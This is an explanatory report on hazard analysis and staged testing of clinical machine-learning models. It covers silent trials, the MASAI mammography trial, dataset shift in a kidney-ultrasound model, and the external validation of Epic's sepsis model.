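FMEA suits servers and batteries, which fail in known ways. It is less suited to the shift-change problem, in which every part works. An engineer who applied FMEA to the steps of the process might still find the problem by asking how "deliver the alert" could go wrong. STPA leads to the problem more directly, because analysts have to consider the timing of every command and what information the controller had when giving it.

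Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with FMEA and similar methods, STPA found all the same scenarios and many more, at much lower cost. But they wrote their handbook to promote STPA's use, and they refer readers to workshop presentations for details of these comparisons. A longer list of scenarios also doesn't prove that a system will have fewer accidents.

### What happened when people tried this on machine learning

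*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews from mid-2022 with 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. The interviewer explained FMEA using the example of a car tyre and STPA using a new surgical technique. Each method was introduced in about five minutes and then discussed for about ten.

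The practitioners thought that both methods would bring order to work that each team was doing in its own way. Many liked that STPA starts with the people who could be harmed, and some noticed that FMEA offers no systematic way to think about how people interact with a model. They were less hopeful that companies would adopt either method, because companies reward product teams for launching products. One manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Participants wanted concrete evidence that STPA works before they would invest in it. The interviews could not provide this evidence because they recorded the first impressions of people without training in safety engineering, and there was too little time to discuss the search for loss scenarios properly.

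The practitioners interviewed also had no common definition of harm, which makes the first step of STPA difficult. Some began with harm to users, others with their company's published principles or with human rights. This matters less on a hospital ward, where nearly everyone agrees that untreated sepsis is a loss. But if a city uses a model to choose whom to investigate for fraud, officials may count an undetected fraud as the loss, while residents may count the investigation of an innocent family. Hazard analysis cannot settle that disagreement, but *From Silos to Systems* argues that a written list of losses at least lets others see and challenge what the analysts left out.

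For that later study, Rismani and two colleagues applied STPA to three real projects. The first was the sepsis model, which was running silently in a Dutch hospital. They learned about it from a published paper and talks with developers. The second was a Canadian research project on software that sets insulin doses, which they discussed with two researchers in regular meetings over several months. The third was the use of image generators by artists planning videos, which they studied through eight interviews and a 15-person workshop. They then wrote a guide called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) and tried it with graduate students.

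Rismani and colleagues found that the four steps of STPA carried over to machine learning with some additions. Analysts should count losses such as privacy and creativity as well as injuries. They should also include the teams that collect data and train the model, and look for scenarios in which retraining or wider use outpaces the safeguards. The sepsis analysis identified twelve unsafe actions at the bedside, including late alarms and alarms so frequent that doctors stop responding. An audit of the model's accuracy would not reveal that a doctor trusts an imperfect alert too much. The researchers checked their results against published research and with experts, but not against faults that later occurred. The study therefore shows that people can apply STPA to these systems, but not how many real hazards it catches.

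The results also depend on who does the analysis and where they draw the system's boundary. In the insulin project, the analysis of the pump and its software identified 17 unsafe actions, all of which involved giving too much or too little insulin. None directly concerned social or ethical risks, although one reason for the project was that clinical trials often leave out minorities and people with several illnesses. Rismani and colleagues recommend having several analysts with different backgrounds and comparing their lists. If two lists have little in common, both have probably missed many hazards.

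STPA is already laborious, and adding analysts makes more work. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) tried to reduce the labour by using OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to help analyse a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. With its help, they listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They said they would not have thought of one of the hazards, which was that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions.

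Much of the work then shifts from writing the list to judging it. At one minute each, reading 1,159 hazards would take more than 19 hours. Even the merged list is five times as long as Leveson and Thomas advise, and some entries are not hazards by their definition. For example, "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing solution rather than a dangerous state. Hong and colleagues warn that developers may rely too much on the model or analyse its suggestions superficially. Their position paper has one worked example, no participants and no comparison with an expert's list. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, so the suggestions would probably be better today, but a team would still need to know which hazards were missing.

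Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied what organisations overlook when they do no such analysis. For *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (2024), they interviewed twelve professionals from ten Dutch government organisations that use or supervise machine learning. They asked broadly about risks and remedies, then sorted the answers using concepts from system safety. They identified five sources of risk: complex organisations, weak safety culture, lack of knowledge, poor data or algorithms, and complex systems. In one case, a citizen kept receiving wrong decisions because one organisation had misunderstood data supplied by another, a problem that tests of either organisation's software alone could easily have missed.

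The interviewees did not mention several things that an STPA analyst would look for, including explicit safety constraints, a control structure and the tendency of systems to become riskier over time. Delfos and colleagues conclude that these deserve more attention. This is at best suggestive evidence of a blind spot, since the interviewees were not safety specialists and people may know about a risk without mentioning it.

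In *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, Dobbe and Wolters (2024) found a related gap in the financial industry. The organisations they studied had routines for building, installing and monitoring models, but these focused on technical measures and left out much of the surrounding work and decision-making. They used published research to identify eight dimensions in which a model's setting can create vulnerabilities, and interviews about two real uses of machine learning to identify seven challenges in dealing with them. They proposed guidelines but did not test them. Other researchers applied system-safety methods after the fact in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*. They identified five types of hazard that could have followed when a large Dutch city introduced a model to help officials detect welfare fraud.

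Few researchers have turned such hazards into tests. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, mainly vehicles, ships and robots. In 29 of them, the analysts examined only the system in operation, although the cause of a model's error may be in its data or training. All 31 papers produced safety requirements, but only four also produced test cases. The invented hospital might require every alert to reach a nurse on duty, but without the 300 simulated alerts, it would not know whether its software met that requirement.

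## How does testing move from stored data to live use?

The hypothetical hospital can cut off a laboratory feed on a copy of its record system, but it needs working nurses to find out whether nurses answer the alerts. Teams therefore test in stages, replacing another simulated part of the system with the real one at each stage. Mistakes in the later stages may injure patients, so teams run the cheap and harmless tests first.

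Medicine has no single agreed sequence of testing stages. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (2026), a literature review, found 46 frameworks. The order below is one workable version, and a team may have to repeat some stages.

| Stage | What is real | What is imitated or missing | Who sees the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Past cases and their outcomes | Live data feeds, staff, time pressure | Developers |
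| External validation | Past cases from another place or period | Live data feeds, staff, time pressure | Developers or, better, outside researchers |
| Workflow simulation | Measured facts about the workplace, such as staffing and delays | Patients, staff and often the model | Developers and the staff who advise them |
| Replay and fault injection | The software, on a copy of the live computers | The cases are old and the faults are staged | Testers |
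| Silent trial | Live cases and live data feeds | Any response to the output | Researchers |
| Supervised pilot | The whole system, in one small unit | Normal scale and normal supervision | Staff in that unit |
| Controlled trial or gradual rollout | The whole system at normal scale | Very little, though people may behave differently when researchers are watching | Staff in the groups chosen to use it |

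### Past cases

Developers build a model on some stored cases and test it on others they have kept aside. The test shows how well the model ranks cases and how many false alarms each alert threshold would produce. It doesn't show whether the model would have had the same information at the time. For example, a hospital may file a blood result under the time when the nurse took the sample, although the laboratory reported it an hour later. A model tested on that record gets the result an hour earlier than it would on the ward. The test cases also become less useful as developers keep adjusting the model after each result, because they are gradually fitting it to those cases.

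In external validation, researchers repeat the test on data from a place or period that the developers did not use. Longo, Merone and colleagues (2026) explain in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* that scanners from different manufacturers record images differently, for instance with thicker or thinner slices, and a model trained on one kind of image may miss more on another. They describe the process as a loop, in which a systematic failure at this stage can send the team back to collecting data.

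Many products reach the market with little evidence of this kind. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* looked at 36 commercial products that analyse images of the eye. Seven had no published peer-reviewed evidence that they worked. Of the 131 studies of the other products, only 38% were independent of the manufacturer, and only 22% included a calculation of how many cases were needed.

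Good results at three hospitals are weak evidence that a fourth will get them too. Because thresholds varied so much between the health systems Wong and colleagues studied, a hospital has to check a threshold on its own patients before using it.

### An imitation workplace

A team can simulate the workplace before it has a model. *A Simulation-First Approach to AI Development* (Farrington, 2025) describes doing this for the blood bank of a large London hospital. Platelets, which help blood clot, last five days at most. The blood bank always issued the oldest unit first, but wards often returned units unused, and by then many were too old to issue again. A model that predicted returns would let staff issue fresh units when they expected to get them back.

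Building that model would have required patient records and a long approval process. Farrington's team instead simulated the blood bank's day, from the morning order to the disposal of expired units, using made-up predictions whose sensitivity and specificity they could set. They set both to 100% to test whether perfect predictions would reduce waste. They did, and a moderately accurate model would also have reduced it. Waste fell much further when the blood bank also changed how many units it ordered each morning, which the team could not have learned by measuring the model's accuracy.

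The same approach would help the invented hospital. If its software sends six alerts an hour on a bad night and the nurse can examine four patients an hour, six patients will be waiting after three hours, and the last will wait 90 minutes. That exceeds the hospital's one-hour limit for antibiotics. A model that caught more sepsis but sent just as many alerts would not shorten the queue.

A simulation contains only what its builders put in. Farrington mentions a tool for detecting diabetic eye disease that Google tried in Thailand, where many of the scans nurses took were too poor for the model to analyse. In a simulation, the nurses would have taken only clear scans unless a programmer had thought to include blurred ones.

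In replay, testers run the real software on stored cases in their original order, at the original speed or faster, and withhold anything staff had not yet recorded at that point. In fault injection, they also cause faults on purpose, such as cutting a data feed, sending the same message twice, setting a clock wrong or delivering a blood result in the wrong units. Testers can stage 60 feed failures in an afternoon, so they learn how the software behaves in situations that might not occur once in months of live use.

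Replaying stored data can't show how acting on the software's output would have changed what happened. If the software raises an alert two hours before the doctors became worried, the record still shows the patient getting antibiotics when the doctors ordered them. Testers also won't inject faults they haven't thought of, which is a reason to do the hazard analysis first.

### Running a model silently at Stanford

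*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes the software that Stanford uses for silent trials inside its Epic electronic record system.

A trigger determines when the model runs. Some triggers are events, such as a doctor signing an order for a blood test. The record system then sends the patient's identifier to a server that holds the model. Other triggers follow a schedule. For example, every 15 minutes the server can request a list of everyone in certain hospital units and score them all. The trigger also determines which patients the model scores, so researchers need to select the same kind of patients for their earlier tests on stored data.

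The server next collects the patient's data. Stanford's researchers train their models on a data warehouse, a research copy of the records with the names removed. This copy has been converted several times and is not up to date, so a live model has to read from the database staff are currently using. Engineers must match every item in one source to its counterpart in the other. If they match an item wrongly, the model still produces a score, but from the wrong information.

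In normal use, DEPLOYR would send the score back to the record system as a column in a patient list, a message or a pop-up alert. In a silent trial, it displays nothing and saves each prediction in a log with the time, the patient's identifier and the inputs. A separate program later looks up what happened to the patient and adds the outcome to the log entry. If the model predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, that program has to wait 30 days. A dashboard then calculates AUROC, calibration and other measures, for all patients and for particular groups.

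Corbin and colleagues silently ran 12 models that predict whether a laboratory result will be abnormal, from 11 January to 15 February 2023. Such models could one day discourage doctors from ordering tests with predictable results. Each model made its prediction when a doctor signed the order. All 12 had a lower AUROC in the silent run than on stored data. The drop was smallest for calcium, from 0.80 to 0.79, and largest for sodium, from 0.79 to 0.71. Corbin and colleagues recommend that hospitals base the final decision to launch on results from silent runs, when they have them.

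They suggest three possible reasons for the fall: patients or practice had changed, some data in the warehouse were not available live, or engineers had matched items imperfectly. The comparison can't separate these, because the stored cases came from 2015 to 2021 and the live ones from 2023. One test would be to run the models again on the warehouse's copy of the same five weeks. If the AUROC recovered, the problem would be in the live data path.

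Computing for the trial cost less than $300, but that excludes the salaries of the engineers and data scientists. Laboratory results are also unusually easy to collect, because they are numbers and arrive soon afterwards. With sepsis, someone may have to read the patient's notes to decide whether the model was right.

A silent trial is also the last chance to measure the model before its use changes the outcomes it predicts. Once staff act on a warning, a patient who would have become ill may stay well, and the correct warning then looks like a false alarm. If doctors used the laboratory models to cancel tests with predictable results, there would be no results to check those predictions against.

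### What silent trials usually leave out

For *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, researchers led from Adelaide University searched for silent trials published between 2015 and 2025 and found 891 articles, of which 75 met their criteria. They report that these studies overwhelmingly measured technical quantities such as AUROC, sensitivity and predictive values. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what clinicians at the site established about the patient, and those checks varied greatly in thoroughness. The studies also paid relatively little attention to how staff would use the tool or what patients and clinicians thought of it.

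A silent trial can't show how nurses respond to alerts, because they never receive them, but many of its other gaps are avoidable. The hospital can count how many alerts each nurse would have received, interview staff, and ask clinicians to review a sample of cases without seeing the model's score. The case reviews matter most, because the same errors in the records can affect both the model and the outcome data used to evaluate it. If doctors missed a patient's sepsis and never recorded it, a correct alert would be counted as false.

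No formal guidelines exist for silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes CANAIRI, a project that is preparing some. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, who also co-wrote the review, wants hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before adopting an AI tool. The case for local testing is strong, but the review does not compare hospitals that ran silent trials with hospitals that skipped them, so it can't show how much harm the trials prevent. Small clinics may also struggle to run one. *The silent trial*, an account of a kidney-ultrasound model, notes that a clinic needs enough patients to finish in a reasonable time.

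### Letting staff act on the output

In a supervised pilot, staff in one unit see the output and may act on it while a project team watches closely. A pilot is good at finding problems like the interrupted data feed and the weakness in the phone call process at Duke, which appear within weeks and can be detected without statistics. It is usually too small to show whether fewer patients die, and the project team's attention may hide problems that appear after the team leaves.

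One way to limit the danger is to let the software's output add a check but never remove one. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, that compared several ways of reading mammograms (breast X-rays). In one, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual without seeing the software's result. If the software's score was above a preset limit, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. An error by the software could cause an unnecessary discussion or further tests, but it could not keep a case that a radiologist had selected out of the meeting.

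Researchers need a comparison group to find out whether a system improves outcomes. In a controlled trial, they randomly assign patients, staff or whole hospitals to groups with or without the system. In a gradual rollout, a hospital can switch the system on ward by ward in random order, and the wards still waiting serve as the comparison. UC San Diego's study of COMPOSER lacked such a group. DEPLOYR can support a trial by showing the system's output in a random share of cases.

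Few products reach testing in live use. HealthDay (2026) reports that Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues at the University of Toronto examined 1,357 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. They could link only 2.5% to a registered prospective trial, and found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for just three devices. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched for studies of medical AI after its development and included only 18 in their review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. Direct evidence from live use was limited, and most of it came from radiology in rich countries.

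Existing trials look encouraging. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues found positive main results in 70 of 86 trials. That share probably overstates how well the technology works, because developers are more likely to trial promising tools and journals are more likely to publish successes.

### When to continue and when to stop

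Each stage needs an acceptance criterion for moving on and a stop rule, which is a result that makes the team pause or go back. The invented hospital might use the following criteria and rules, with numbers that are again only illustrations.

| Stage | Move on if | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | The model flags at least 80% of sepsis cases and at least 15% of its alerts are right | An input turns out to exist only when a doctor already suspected sepsis |
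| External validation | The model meets the same limits at each of three other hospitals | It flags fewer than 70% of cases at any of them |
| Workflow simulation | Nurses reach 95% of flagged patients within 30 minutes on a busy night | Even perfect predictions do not bring treatment forward |
| Replay and fault injection | The software passes every test from the hazard analysis | It attaches a score to the wrong patient even once |
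| Silent trial | Sensitivity is 80%, give or take 5 percentage points | More than 5% of patients have missing inputs |
| Supervised pilot | Nurses examine 90% of flagged patients within 30 minutes | A patient comes to serious harm and the alert may have contributed |
| Controlled trial or rollout | Patients do no worse than the comparison group, within an agreed margin | An early check shows later treatment in the group with alerts |

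The two columns require different amounts of evidence. The hospital wants to be fairly sure that the system works before moving on, but it should need only a reasonable suspicion to stop a pilot, because waiting for proof could allow more injuries. A pause also causes little disruption if the ward can go back to its old routine, so the staff should keep practising that routine during the pilot.

### How many cases are enough

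The invented hospital chose its 300 simulated alerts because about 3/*p* trials without a failure are enough to show that a failure rate is below *p*. This rule comes from setting the chance of *n* successes in a row equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives:

p ≈ 3/n

A test of 1,000 cases without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A hospital that handles 50,000 cases a year could still have up to about 150 failures annually.

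To show that a fault occurs less than once in 100,000 cases, the hospital would need about 300,000 cases without a failure. In five weeks, Stanford's silent trial covered about 19,000 patients who had a blood count. At that pace, 300,000 cases would take about a year and a half, and somebody would have to establish the right answer for each one. If one failure occurred, the hospital would need about 474,000 cases in total to support the same claim, and if two occurred, about 630,000.

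In small tests, the number of runs needed also grows quickly with each failure. *CORE-RL* (2026) reports that showing with 90% confidence that a simulated robot's failure rate is below 5% takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

If a test has too few cases, the most likely result may be no failures, even for a system that does fail. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this point to tests that try to provoke language models into harmful answers. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, a set of 313 prompts has a 73% chance of provoking none.

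Carmakers have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety, and concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before a launch. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show a death rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. This figure also follows from the 3/*n* rule, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million.

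Besides independent cases, the rule requires the system and its surroundings to stay the same throughout. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, accepts that such assumptions are normally wrong but defends the calculation, because a claim is certainly too strong if the evidence for it would be too thin even under ideal conditions. The post also criticizes Kalra and Paddock for treating miles driven as the only evidence, since no developer would put a car on the road without many precautions, and test driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify.

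The hospital can also test for a one-in-100,000 fault this way. It can't wait for enough cases, but it can cause the fault deliberately in a replay and check that the software catches it. This shows whether patients are protected when the fault happens, but not how often it will happen.

Test cases must also occur in the same proportions as in real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends re-weighting the results when they do not. If a system fails in 9 of 900 daytime tests (1%) and 5 of 100 night-time tests (5%), its overall failure rate is 1.4%. But if 40% of real cases come at night, the expected failure rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5%, or 2.6%.

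To measure sensitivity, a hospital has to count the people who have the condition and not everyone it tests. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error *d* around a sensitivity *s* is:

number of true cases = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d²

Estimating a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 percentage points requires 246 sepsis patients. If 4% of patients have sepsis, the silent trial has to include about 6,150 patients, and more if the hospital wants the same precision for women and men separately.

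### A whole reading process on trial

In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms. The MASAI trial, run from Lund University, tested a process in which software helped decide how many radiologists read each examination. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the new process or the usual one.

In the new process, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on suspicious areas. They still decided whom to recall for further tests. If the software failed to produce a score, the examination went back to the usual process. This happened for 306 of the first 39,996 women in this group.

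*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial with a rule for stopping early in case one radiologist missed cancers that two would have found. Standard double reading found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and the researchers decided in advance that they could stop the trial if the new process found only 3. They checked after about 80,000 women had enrolled, because they needed that many to measure such a rare outcome. Screening had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it, so they continued the trial. Three-quarters of the women had joined by then, so the rule could have protected only the rest. As an earlier warning, the researchers also monitored the share of women recalled across both groups combined, although a fall in the software group alone would have appeared there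 at only about half its size.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload for the full trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the main result, the number of interval cancers. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of a woman's last one.

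| | With software | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The new process found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The researchers had set out to show that it would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers than the usual process. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the new process narrowly passed. Because that interval includes no difference, the trial does not establish that the software prevents interval cancers, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases".

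The improvement in sensitivity may also overstate the benefit to patients. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the software group, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the others may be cancers that the next screening would have found, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Some may be cancers that would never have caused harm, and finding those raises the measured sensitivity without helping anyone. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, which suggests earlier detection, but the software group also had more cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue (68 against 45). Lång and colleagues raised the possibility of overtreatment in their first report, and results from later screening rounds should help to settle it.

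The trial tested the scores, the marks, the radiologists and the backup routine together, so the contribution of each is unknown. All the readings were done at one centre, with one make of X-ray machine and one version of the software. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. The researchers are keeping the mammograms to test updated versions of the software, but a test on stored data could not show how radiologists respond to the new scores.

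Other trials have combined software and radiologists differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with ScreenTrustCAD, in which software replaced one of two radiologists, and a Korean study in which it assisted a single radiologist. The review calculates an average effect across the three but advises against using it, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

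Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt AI-supported screening. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Lund University that starting is fairly easy and in principle only means adding software to existing computer systems. Installation may be that simple, but a region that hid the scores from its radiologists, or let inexperienced ones read alone, would be using a process that MASAI did not test.

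## Which data and software faults appear on live cases?

Connecting a model to a hospital's computers can make its predictions worse even if nobody changes the model. In 2020, doctors and computer scientists at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto ran a silent trial of a model that had ranked stored kidney scans well, and it did no better than chance on new patients.

### A model that flagged every kidney

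Hydronephrosis is a swelling of one or both kidneys that occurs when urine does not drain properly. Some infants recover without treatment, while others have an obstruction and need surgery. Doctors usually repeat ultrasound scans every three to six months for several years. Some children also have a test that involves a radioactive tracer, a needle and a urinary catheter. The Toronto team hoped a model could identify the children who would need surgery, so that others could avoid some of these tests.

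The model estimated the probability of an obstruction from two still images of a kidney. The team counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery. *The silent trial* reports that the original dataset had 1,643 kidneys from 294 children, counting repeat scans separately. The AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth held out for testing. The team set the alert threshold to catch about 90% of obstructed kidneys. On the test images, the model caught 92% of obstructed kidneys and correctly cleared 69% of unobstructed kidneys.

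From August to December 2020, researchers ran the model on 523 new kidneys, of which 136 were obstructed. The AUROC fell to 0.50. The model flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity rose to 100%, and anyone who looked only at sensitivity would have thought the model had improved.

The team considered three differences between the old and new data as possible explanations. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61. Right kidneys made up 42% of obstructed kidneys, up from 36%. The images also looked different, although the team had cropped and adjusted both sets in the same way. The team tested these explanations one at a time on the same 523 kidneys.

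| Change | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side added as inputs | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Both added, then every age set to zero | 0.57 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Both added, then every side set to zero | 0.54 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Images re-saved as JPEG, age and side included | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Images re-saved as JPEG, no age or side | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |

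The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, and the new ones were PNGs. Repeating the usual preparation steps did not help, but saving the prepared images as JPEGs and reading them back in did. JPEG compression discards fine detail and leaves faint marks, while PNG does neither. The network may have come to depend on traces of compression that a doctor would not notice, though the team did not establish which difference in the files mattered.

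In the first result, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC ran from 0.50 to 0.50. Even a useless model normally has a wider interval, because its AUROC varies slightly by chance from sample to sample. An interval with no width suggests that nearly every kidney got the same score, since the AUROC counts ties as half. That points to a broken input more than to a change in the patients.

The team then retrained the model on the original and new cases and ran a second silent trial on 711 more kidneys. The AUROC was 0.91, with 97% sensitivity and 54% specificity. Only 75 of these kidneys were obstructed, so the model raised about 73 true alerts and 293 false ones, which means about one alert in five was correct. A version that used only the images had an AUROC of 0.92, so the model did not need the child's age or which kidney was scanned as inputs.

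This case is a good reason to check the data path before changing the model. Re-saving the files recovered most of the lost accuracy without any new training cases. If the team had immediately retrained the model on the PNG files, accuracy might also have risen, but nobody would have known that the model was sensitive to file formats. The next change to the clinic's export software could have lowered accuracy again.

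The trial doesn't show how much of the final 0.91 came from the file format, because the team had also retrained the model by then. It also doesn't show that the model would work at another hospital. Evidence for particular groups is limited too. In the second trial, the model caught every obstructed kidney in girls, but there were only six. Even if those six were independent cases, the result would be compatible with a model that misses up to 39% of obstructed kidneys in girls.

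### When the data change

The switch from JPEG to PNG is an example of dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use. If *x* stands for a model's inputs and *y* for the outcome, the probability of any combination of the two is:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

A shift can affect either part. Corbin and colleagues list three forms:

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(x), such as the new file format in Toronto.
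- Label shift is a change in how common the outcome is, P(y), such as a rise in sepsis cases in winter.
- Concept shift is a change in what the inputs mean, P(y | x). For example, the same fever and low oxygen level may point to a different illness during an epidemic.

If only the base rate changes, the share of alerts that are correct changes but the AUROC does not. If the meaning of the inputs changes, the model can rank cases less accurately, which lowers the AUROC.

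Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a shift that affected many hospitals at once. Sepsis alerts from Epic's model jumped when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients after cancelling planned operations. COVID-19 can cause vital signs and test results that the model associates with sepsis. The cancellations also removed many relatively healthy patients, which would raise the share of patients with alerts. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, since severe COVID-19 can lead to sepsis, so the number of alerts alone doesn't measure how much worse the model had become.

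A shift can also occur between departments of the same hospital. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's model at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the northeastern United States. For predicting sepsis within eight hours of each score, the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Most people in intensive care already have abnormal readings, which makes it harder for the model to distinguish those who will develop sepsis. A hospital that tested the model only in its emergency department would overestimate its performance on wards and in intensive care.

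The first version of the Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

### Information that arrives too late

Leakage occurs when the data used to build or test a model contain information that the model will not have when it makes a live prediction. Developers can easily make this mistake because they usually work with the records of patients who have already gone home. A diagnosis that a doctor entered on day five can appear in the same row as a temperature from day one. The model learns to use the diagnosis and scores well on the test cases, which contain the same late entries, but on a live case that field is still empty when the model makes its prediction.

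The choice of test cases can leak information too. Corbin and colleagues warn against excluding patients for reasons that become known only after the prediction. If a developer removes everyone whose diagnosis was still uncertain at discharge, the test includes only the clear cases, but a hospital can't tell on the first day which patients to leave out.

A recent silent trial in London may have been affected by leakage. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that used first-day data to predict whether children with heart conditions would stay at Great Ormond Street Hospital for one to three days or for four or more, which could help staff plan bed use. The model was right for 88% of 302 stored test cases. When the hospital then ran it silently on 1,052 admissions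 from January to June 2024, it was right for about 78%.

Rigny and colleagues call the live results consistent with the earlier test. That is generous, because the share of wrong predictions rose from 12% to about 22%. Part of the fall came from a different mix of patients. Short stays are harder to predict, and they made up 27% of the test cases but, judging by the published results, about 37% of the live ones. This explains little of the drop, however. If the model had still identified 79% of short stays and 91% of long ones, its accuracy with the new mix would have been:

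0.37 × 0.79 + 0.63 × 0.91 ≈ 0.87

In fact, it identified only 70% of short stays and 82% of long ones.

The study does not establish why, but the diagnosis codes are one possible cause. The researchers assumed that these codes were available before admission, since children usually reach this specialist hospital with a diagnosis from elsewhere, and assigned them all to the first day. If staff added or corrected some codes later, the stored cases contained information that the live model lacked. The researchers also combined the training and test cases when converting the records into numbers, so the test cases were not entirely new to the software. The patients of 2024 may also have differed from those of 2021 to 2023.

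The hospital could test the first explanation by rerunning the model on the same 1,052 admissions with the final diagnosis codes. If accuracy rose back towards 88%, late codes would be the likely cause.

### A sepsis model that followed the doctors

A model can also rely on a misleading cue, a pattern that accompanies the outcome in the training data but does not help with the task. One example is a doctor's order for a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. Unlike leaked information, a misleading cue may be available when the model makes its prediction. Rismani and colleagues listed this kind of hazard for the Dutch sepsis model.

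The best-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic released in 2018 and hundreds of US hospitals adopted. The first version was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a risk score. Its inputs included antibiotic prescriptions, and Wong and colleagues list this as a possible reason for its poor results elsewhere.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the results were poor:

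- The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays.
- It missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%.
- About 12% of its alerts were right.
- Its AUROC was 0.63, against the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

The model also added little to what doctors already knew. It flagged only 183 sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh explained why his team found the tool less accurate than Epic had claimed. Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis, although hospitals bill in different ways. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh's team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh did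 not think Epic had miscalculated, but he considered its definition of sepsis less useful for patients.

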